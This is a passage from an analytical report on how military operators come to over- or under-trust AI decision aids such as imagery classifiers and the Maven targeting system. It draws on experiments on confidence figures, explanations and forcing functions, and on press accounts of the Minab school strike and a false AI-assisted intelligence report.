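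Correcting an AI aid's confidence figures is better than warning people about them. If local tests show that labels displayed with 90% confidence are right 75% of the time, the developer can change the displayed figure to 75%. Accurate figures may not be enough to improve decisions, however. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites one experiment in which confidence figures helped people calibrate their trust but did not by themselves improve joint decisions, and another in which exaggerated confidence made people more accurate. A targeting aid should still not exaggerate its confidence, because an officer who needs to be 95% certain before a strike cannot apply that threshold to an inflated figure.

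### Statements of strengths and weaknesses

A confidence figure comes from the model's own calculations, while a statement of strengths and weaknesses is based on the model's past accuracy, for example that it was right on 90% of desert images and 50% of town images.

Behzad and colleagues compared the two in their US Army-funded experiment with civilians. They trained a second, simpler model on the AI's mistakes to sort cases into groups, and showed participants how often the AI had been right in the current case's group. The table shows the odds that participants followed the AI, relative to people who saw only its suggestion.

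| Information added to the suggestion | AI right | AI wrong, low figure shown | AI wrong, high figure shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 1.3 | 1.4 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Confidence in this case | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar cases | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The overall accuracy figure made people follow the AI a little more, whether it was right or wrong. This might reduce under-reliance, but it does not help people spot bad suggestions. Both kinds of case-by-case information did help them do so, as long as the figure was low when the AI was wrong. Misleadingly high figures did less harm when they showed accuracy on similar cases, but the difference was not significant.

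A unit can write such a statement from its own test results and update it after each retest, even if the vendor's confidence figures are unreliable.

### Explanations

An explanation can reduce over-reliance if it gives the user something to check. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. For example, if an AI labels a vehicle as a launcher and outlines its rail, an analyst can check the outline at a glance. A paragraph about the vehicle's suspicious surroundings gives her more to read and may not help her judge the label.

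A fluent explanation can also persuade people that a wrong answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 civilians check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. Thirty percent of the facts were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published acceptance and accuracy rates.

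| Material for checking | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | Right answers rejected (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 60% | 2% |

People with AI explanations missed far more errors, but this did not show in overall accuracy, which was between 81% and 86% in all three groups and did not differ significantly. They also trusted the AI more, averaging 5.4 out of 7 on the three-item questionnaire, compared with 4.1 for those with the full article. Both kinds of automated help reduced reported workload.

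If analysts accept too much of the AI's advice, the evaluator should give them quick access to the original evidence, such as the part of the image that led to the flag. Explanations that support the AI's answer make more sense for analysts who reject too much of its advice.

### A first judgement before the advice

The system can hide its label until the operator has entered her own. This requires her to look at the image herself, and a disagreement between the two labels prompts her to look again. Hiding the label is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick, intuitive decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose.

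*AI Watchdog* reports that forcing functions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in one-off decisions. But three forcing functions failed to reduce bias in an experiment where 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In the diabetes study, reflective questions from the AI added effort without significantly improving accuracy, though only 18 people received them, too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

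Many experiments on other remedies, including those with the city photos and the diabetes questions, required every participant to make a first judgement, so they cannot show the effect of making one.

The main drawback is that the tool saves little time if the analyst has to judge every image before she sees its label. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* adds that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce both performance and trust. One compromise is to require a first judgement for all town images and a random tenth of desert images. The unit would then still collect the first answers it needs to calculate reliance scores.

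### Interventions triggered by high or low trust

A system can also intervene only when the user's trust seems very high or very low. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with laypeople who answered science questions and doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. After each of 30 cases, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

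When trust fell below 5, the system added reasons for its answer. When trust rose above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. These were the results for 60 laypeople who worked with a real language model:

| | No intervention | Triggered explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Final accuracy when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

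These figures cover only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. Supporting explanations worked less well when the system showed them every time, and showing them that often lowered the doctors' accuracy. In a separate test with laypeople, a ten-second wait after the advice reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust.

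The results are promising, but few military users could rate their trust after every decision or learn the correct answer straight away. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from the record of each person's decisions and the AI's results, instead of asking for it. The estimates from their best method had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings.

High trust can also be justified. An analyst who rates the imagery tool 9 out of 10 for desert images may be right, and repeated counter-arguments could lead her to reject good advice. It would be safer to intervene when her estimate of the tool's accuracy is far from its measured accuracy in that setting.

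Warnings that never change seem to do little. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system that tracks users' trust and the AI's reliability during a task. Users' trust did not change on 16 of 25 occasions when the AI's performance got worse, and a warning that appeared every time had almost no effect. The experiment cannot show whether more active prompts work, because a researcher chose when to issue them.

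*Wires Crossed in A Digital World* (Chaparro Osman, Rebensky and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system for intelligence analysts. It recommends news articles and is meant to predict from users' behaviour when trust is falling, so that it can intervene. As a first step, two people walked through a mock-up. They tended to open the good recommendations and reject the poor ones unread, as users with well-calibrated trust should. A system that treated each rejection as a loss of trust would try to repair trust that was already appropriate.

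### Matching the AI to its user

Another way to raise trust is to make the AI decide as its user would. In the Moment, a programme of the US military's research agency DARPA, explores this for problems such as battlefield triage, where experts disagree and there may be no right answer. The idea is that a medic will delegate more readily to an AI that shares her priorities.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study that researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell and the company SoarTech ran as part of this programme, with 263 civilians who had no medical training. Participants chose which casualty to treat in written scenarios. They then saw an artificial decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a similar scenario, and rated their trust in it. One group saw its reasons, a second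 could open them with a button, and a third received none.

Participants were more likely to give a higher trust rating when the AI had made the same choice as they had (odds ratio 1.87, p = 0.02). But agreement and trust were only weakly correlated (0.15 among participants recruited through Reddit and 0.22 among those from a crowdsourcing site), so agreement accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust in the first group and 5% in the second. Trust was lower without explanations, but this could have been due to chance (p = 0.10).

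Smith and colleagues' regression does not support their conclusion that explanations had most effect on people who already agreed with the AI. Compared with letting people see reasons by pressing a button, giving no reasons reduced the odds of a higher rating by about 36% among people who disagreed with the AI and by about 10% among those who agreed. The estimated effect was larger among those who disagreed, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.36).

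The study measured trust but not the quality of decisions, so it does not show whether participants were right to trust an AI that resembled them. In a factual task, that trust might well be misplaced. If the imagery tool copied every judgement of an analyst who is right 70% of the time, she might come to trust it completely, but it would never correct her errors.

Matching an aid to its user is easier to defend for priorities than for facts. A planning aid could reflect how much risk a commander accepts, but it should not reproduce his optimistic estimates of how fast trucks move on bad roads. An evaluator can test the factual parts separately and compare a matched version of the aid with an unmatched one. If the matched version raises trust but not accuracy, matching has only made the aid more persuasive.

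### Training

Operators can practise on cases with planted errors. Patriot crews never had such practice with false alarms. Extra errors teach operators what failures look like but also lower their trust, so trainers should follow up with cases that have realistic error rates for each setting. The experiment with city photos suggests that trainers should also point out what the tool does well, since participants who learned of one fault lost trust in predictions that were no worse than before.

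Feedback on a person's own reliance is more specific. After a block of 50 images, the trainer can show an analyst how often she rejected correct advice and accepted wrong advice, with separate figures for desert and towns. The closest evidence again comes from the diabetes study, in which 18 civilians saw a chart of their own and the AI's performance over time. Their accuracy may have improved, but the result was not significant (p = 0.092).

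General knowledge of AI is the only remedy with some military evidence behind it, and that evidence is indirect. West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI tools, and they showed less automation bias than the public. They also had a stronger background in AI, averaging 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 for the public. But in the regression by Kahn and colleagues, being a cadet predicted who followed wrong advice, while background in AI did not. Other military training, or the kind of person who enters West Point, could explain the difference, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove the AI training caused it.

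A unit could get a clearer answer by randomly choosing half of its analysts to take a course first, then testing everyone before the other half takes it.

### Working out whether a remedy helps

Many remedies for over-reliance also make people reject more good advice. Suppose that analysts accept 80% of the imagery tool's right advice and 60% of its wrong advice when they disagree with it. The unit introduces a ten-second pause at each disagreement, and these rates fall to 60% and 30%. The rates are invented, and the errors of the analysts and the tool are independent. These are the results for 1,000 images in each setting:

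| | Desert, before | Desert, after | Towns, before | Towns, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 216 of 270 | 162 of 270 | 120 of 150 | 90 of 150 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 42 of 70 | 21 of 70 | 210 of 350 | 105 of 350 |
| Final accuracy | 87.4% | 84.1% | 61.0% | 68.5% |

In towns, the pause prevents 105 errors and causes 30. In the desert it prevents only 21 and causes 54, because the tool is usually right there when the two disagree. If r is the share of disagreements in which the tool is right, the pause improves accuracy when

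fall in right advice accepted × r < fall in wrong advice accepted × (1 − r)

With falls of 20 and 30 percentage points, r has to be below 60%. It is 30% in towns and 79% in the desert.

The fact that some errors are worse than others does not automatically justify the pause in the desert. An analyst who rejects a correct "truck" label calls a truck a launcher, which could lead to a wrongful strike, as could accepting an incorrect "launcher" label. The unit could instead use the pause only when the tool labels an image "launcher" after the analyst has called it a truck. If launchers and trucks are equally common, analysts would then miss 27 more launchers in 1,000 desert images and call about 10 fewer trucks launchers. This would be worthwhile if a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a missed target.

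Using the pause at every disagreement would add about 57 minutes per 1,000 desert images and 83 minutes per 1,000 town images. It would raise average accuracy across the two settings from 74% to 76%. Analysts who followed the tool only on desert images would reach 80% without any pause.

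## What combat conditions do to the operator's choice

Most participants in the experiments described so far worked for one short session, and nobody died if they were wrong. Combat conditions are different, and they can change how operators use advice even if their trust in the tool stays the same.

### Seconds per decision and the length of the queue

During an operation, suggestions keep arriving, so the time an operator spends on one leaves less for the next. A laboratory test can set short deadlines without reproducing this pressure. Participants in the nine-country aircraft test had even less time for each answer than the Patriot crew, but they judged only ten aircraft.

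*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran with the help of the Maven Smart System, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure how long anyone had to review a target, because many teams work in parallel and planners choose many targets before a war starts. Maven also may not have proposed every target. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, writes that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day.

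The time for each target depends on the number of reviewers. Suppose 1,000 targets arrive in 24 hours and each member of staff works for 12 of them. A cell of 2,000 people, about the size of the Iraq-war cell that twenty Maven users later matched, could spend 24 working hours on each target. A cell of 20 could spend about 14 minutes. (This is only arithmetic and does not describe the cells that worked on Iran.)

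Calibrated trust helps an analyst choose which flags to check, but it doesn't give her time to check them all. Suppose the analyst has ten minutes for 200 flags from her imagery tool, half from the desert and half from towns. If opening an original image takes 30 seconds, she can check 20 of them. About 60 flags are wrong, 10 from the desert and 50 from towns. Checking 20 flags at random would catch about 6 errors. If she knows the tool is less reliable in towns and checks only town flags, she would catch about 10. To stop the remaining town errors, she would have to hold back the 80 unchecked town flags, including about 40 that show real launchers. Her commander has to decide whether to accept that loss, however well calibrated her trust is.

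A test should therefore reproduce the queue as well as the deadline for each image. The evaluator can lengthen the queue in steps and record how many originals the analysts still open in each setting.

### Fatigue

In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) expect faster decisions to turn planning into a continuous 24-hour cycle, though staff, unlike the software, need rest.

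The West Point, aviator and F-16 experiments did not test people at the end of a long night, so they provide little evidence about tired users. If users switched to the tool's answer more often late in a shift, that would not prove automation bias, because fatigue may also have made their own answers less accurate. If fatigue lowers the analyst's accuracy from 70% to 60%, the tool is right in 86% of the desert cases where she and the tool disagree, instead of 79%, and she has better reason to follow it. In towns, where the tool is right half the time, she should still prefer her own judgement unless her accuracy falls below 50%. An evaluator who tests a night shift needs to measure how accurate tired analysts are without the tool, as well as how often they follow it.

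### Orders and shared responsibility

Orders and training can determine the operator's choice before a suggestion appears, as they largely did for the Patriot crew. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, lists organisational pressure among the factors that make decisions less reliable, and calls for clear rules requiring human verification of lethal actions. Such a rule does little if operators are not given time to follow it. Before interpreting a high acceptance rate, an evaluator should ask operators whether they may reject a suggestion on their own authority, and what happens to them if they do.

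Responsibility in a targeting process is also spread over many people. A second reviewer adds safety only if he can see something the first could not and can be heard in time. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. The case shows this problem, although AI advice was not central to it. The ship fired at two friendly jets within about a minute and hit one, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The first clear warning from outside the cruiser came from a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group, who noticed friendly tracks on a contact that the ship had treated as a missile. Navy investigators quoted by The Washington Times (2025) found that the captain had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it.

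### The false report about a Chinese ship

In another case, the people about to act apparently did not know that AI was involved. The CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

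Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN at length. Two sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that an analyst at a special operations command had produced it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

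Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, considers the incident a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, but Keating notes that CNN did not explain exactly how the analyst used the AI. Without knowing what the analyst asked and checked, nobody can tell whether the cause was misplaced trust, haste or poor training. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to pass on their uncertainty. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

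Because the officers who planned the boarding were relying on a colleague's report, an evaluator could not have detected this risk by giving them a questionnaire about trust in AI the day before. Having more people read the same summary adds little protection if the error does not show in it. Marking the statements that came from a chatbot and linking each to its source would at least let later readers check them.

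### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The public accounts of the cause come from journalists and their sources. According to Military Times, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school.

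Bloomberg also spoke to officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article summarising Bloomberg's findings, lists flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also describes reliance on Maven as one of several causes, so both headlines overstate AI's role. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

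The Pentagon has not settled the matter. Investigators began interviewing service members after an independent inquiry opened in March, but CNN later reported that the Pentagon had delayed its intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

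Palantir's denial and the charge of over-reliance could both be true. Software can process an old record exactly as designed and still propose a school as a target, and the people who accept the proposal may be relying on it too much. An accuracy figure measured with current data would not have warned them, and neither would a second look at the same database. A recent image or a call to someone who knew the town might have revealed the error. If the note about the school was on a reviewer's screen and he passed over it because Maven raised no alert, that was an error of omission. If the note never reached a reviewer, the fault lay in how the organisation handled information. An evaluator would need the logs to determine which happened.

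Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that after the strike Palantir changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. The company has also made civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Before relying on the change, a unit should test it with planted out-of-date records.

### An adversary who wants the tool to fail

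An enemy can deliberately cause the tool errors that the calculations so far treat as accidents. Balis and O'Neill expect sophisticated adversaries to feed false data into decision systems or overload them with irrelevant material. Adversaries can also target people, and *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts*, from the trade publication GovCon Wire, warns that AI-generated content can impair the decisions of even experienced military planners.

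Suppose a new decoy cuts the imagery tool's accuracy in the desert from 90% to 60% but does not fool the analyst, who stays at 70%. When the two disagree there, the tool is now right 39% of the time, down from 79%, so her habit of following it, once well founded, is now a mistake. An enemy has most to gain by attacking a tool where its users trust it most, because they check it least there.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, add that shared AI designs leave fewer people able to recognise deception. If every unit in a division uses the same classifier, one decoy can fool them all, so agreement between units does not confirm that a target is real.

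Deception can also push trust too low. An enemy who triggers false alarms for a week may teach operators to ignore the real one that follows. Balis and O'Neill mention deliberate erosion of trust in AI as one reason headquarters must be able to work without AI.

### Late and missing feedback

Operators can notice such changes only if they find out which suggestions were right. Balis and O'Neill compare defence with financial trading, where results often show whether an AI decided well. In defence, results come later and have several possible causes, and exercises only approximate real operations.

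Twenty confirmed results from towns would usually be enough to show the analyst that the tool is far worse there than in the desert. A tool that is right half the time will get at least 4 of 5 cases right by luck 19% of the time, but it will get at least 16 of 20 right less than 1% of the time.

Feedback in war is incomplete and selective. Suppose an operator forwards 100 town flags, of which 50 are wrong, and hears about only one error in ten. If she takes silence as success, she will count 5 errors and conclude that the tool is 95% accurate. A damage report may make this worse, since it can confirm that a missile destroyed the building but not what the building was. She may learn nothing about the flags she rejected or the launchers the tool never flagged.

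When operators see a bad result, they still have to work out whose advice to blame. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with 26 video-game players who commanded a carrier group in a simulated naval battle. Each player divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's, with one AI advising on defence and another on attack. In each of six games that counted, players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, with 30 seconds to make each one. They could see the running score but were not told which decisions had helped or hurt.

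Neither adviser was ideal. Players scored best when they sent out defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser favoured sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack mattered less, according to Parakh and Feigh. Yet after bad games, players often overruled the attack adviser by delaying their attack and left their defence as it was, even though the defence advice was the bigger problem.

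The statistics behind this result are weaker than they look. Parakh and Feigh report a significant test (p = 0.002) as evidence that results influenced how often players changed the timing of their attack. But the published coefficients and test statistic match a plain count of games by timing and result, whether or not the player changed anything afterwards:

| Timing of the attack | Game ended badly | Game ended well |
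|---|---|---|
| Early | 11 | 4 |
| Late | 2 | 10 |

These counts, inferred from the regression, cover cases in which the player kept the same defence in the next game. Early attacks more often coincided with bad results, so delaying the attack may have been a reasonable correction. The experiment had no group with immediate feedback on each decision, so it cannot show that delayed feedback caused the players' mistakes. It does illustrate why an analyst who hears only that last night's strikes went badly cannot tell whether the imagery tool, the planning aid or her own judgement was at fault.

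A unit can reduce the problem by checking whether a random sample of the AI's suggestions, including rejected ones, was correct and giving the results to the operators who handled them. The sample has to be random because, left to themselves, people mostly report major failures and successes. Mackiewicz recommends after-action reports on where AI choices worked and where they failed, and these could record the same information.

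### Whether human review is real at this speed

Armed forces often answer worries about AI by promising that a person approves each strike. Critics doubt that this approval means much when suggestions arrive so fast. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). According to O'Connor, former officials think that the systems used against Iran largely did what their programmers intended, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. One of these officials, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, adds that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

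Balis and O'Neill predicted in 2022 that beyond a certain speed people would become "decision-monitors", although the decisions left to them would probably be the hardest. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear that a commander who defers to software day after day gets less practice at judging for himself, and so gradually loses the skill he needs to overrule it. They cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time even when these were wrong. The estimate for the West Point cadets was about 8%, so no single acceptance rate applies to every user and task.

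Others think that trained users and commanders can keep real control. David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, believes that a human made the final decision at Minab, according to EconoTimes. This is only his opinion, and a human decision based on a false record would not have protected the school. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Maven project, told the LA Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Shanahan also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, which suggests that too few people may be able to do this verification. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

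The West Point and F-16 experiments give this more hopeful view some support, but the cadets could check each aircraft by eye and the simulator's users got feedback after every decision. Few targeting staffs have either advantage. The case of the Chinese ship partly supports both views, because people stopped the operation, but only after aircraft had taken off.

Faster software could also leave more time for review. Balis and O'Neill report that a British armoured infantry brigade used automated tools to complete parts of its planning ten times faster. Depending on the commander's priorities, a staff that finishes a task in one hour instead of ten can spend some of the other nine checking the plan, or use them to produce nine more.

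Approval records cannot settle the dispute. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. One reviewer rejects exactly those 50. Another rejects 50 at random and catches only two or three of the wrong ones. Both approve 95% of proposals. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to plant false targets in an exercise and raise the pace in steps. If a cell catches 18 of 20 planted errors at ten proposals an hour and 6 of 20 at forty, the commander knows what the faster pace costs and can set a limit before the war rather than during it. (These figures are invented.)

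### Trust in the organisation

No reviewer can set that limit alone, and this is close to the central argument of Balis and O'Neill. They distinguish five "trust points", at which people need an appropriate level of trust:

- **Deployment:** the purpose for which the organisation uses AI.
- **Data:** the information that goes into the system.
- **Process:** how the system handles that information, and how people work around it.
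- **Output:** what the system produces.
- **Organisational system:** the structures, commanders and checks through which the armed force uses the result.

They consider the last of the five the most difficult and arguably the most critical. They argue that an armed force that adds AI to an unchanged headquarters will merely digitise its old procedures. They also describe the five as multiplicative, so that zero trust at one point makes overall trust zero. This works as a warning against neglecting any of them, but not as a formula, because they give no scale for measuring or multiplying the five. An evaluator should report each separately.

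The press accounts of Minab, if they are right, support the emphasis on organisation. An operator could have known how often Maven's recommendations were correct in tests and still not have known that an agency had failed to update a record. Staff whose job was to protect civilians might have noticed, but there were reportedly fewer of them. Asking the operator how much she trusts Maven would not reveal either problem. The evaluator could instead ask her how old the data are, who is responsible for updating them and whom she can call if something looks wrong, then check her answers.

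Confidence can also pass from people to machines. Balis and O'Neill describe French parachute regiments that lost confidence when the army introduced machines to pack their parachutes, and regained it after the army made the machines' supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute. The rule gave the supervisor a strong reason to find faults, so it probably made the parachutes more trustworthy as well as more trusted. A targeting aid has no equally simple test, because its mistakes kill other people, often far away, and may never be discovered.

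The US Air Force is now having a similar debate about AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own. According to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. Comfort is a poor target, since airmen can become comfortable with an unreliable agent. Permissions can do more good if they are based on test results, for example by letting an agent draft a supply plan but not send it. When an airman delegates a whole task, as the Army aviators did, he gives no first answer of his own to compare with the agent's, so an evaluator has to examine which tasks he delegates and how soon he notices a planted fault.

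Balis and O'Neill also raise the idea of "continuing trustworthiness", modelled on the rules that keep aircraft fit to fly. Just as an engineer can ground an aircraft, someone would have the authority to withdraw a decision aid whose data had gone out of date, without waiting for each operator to lose trust in it.
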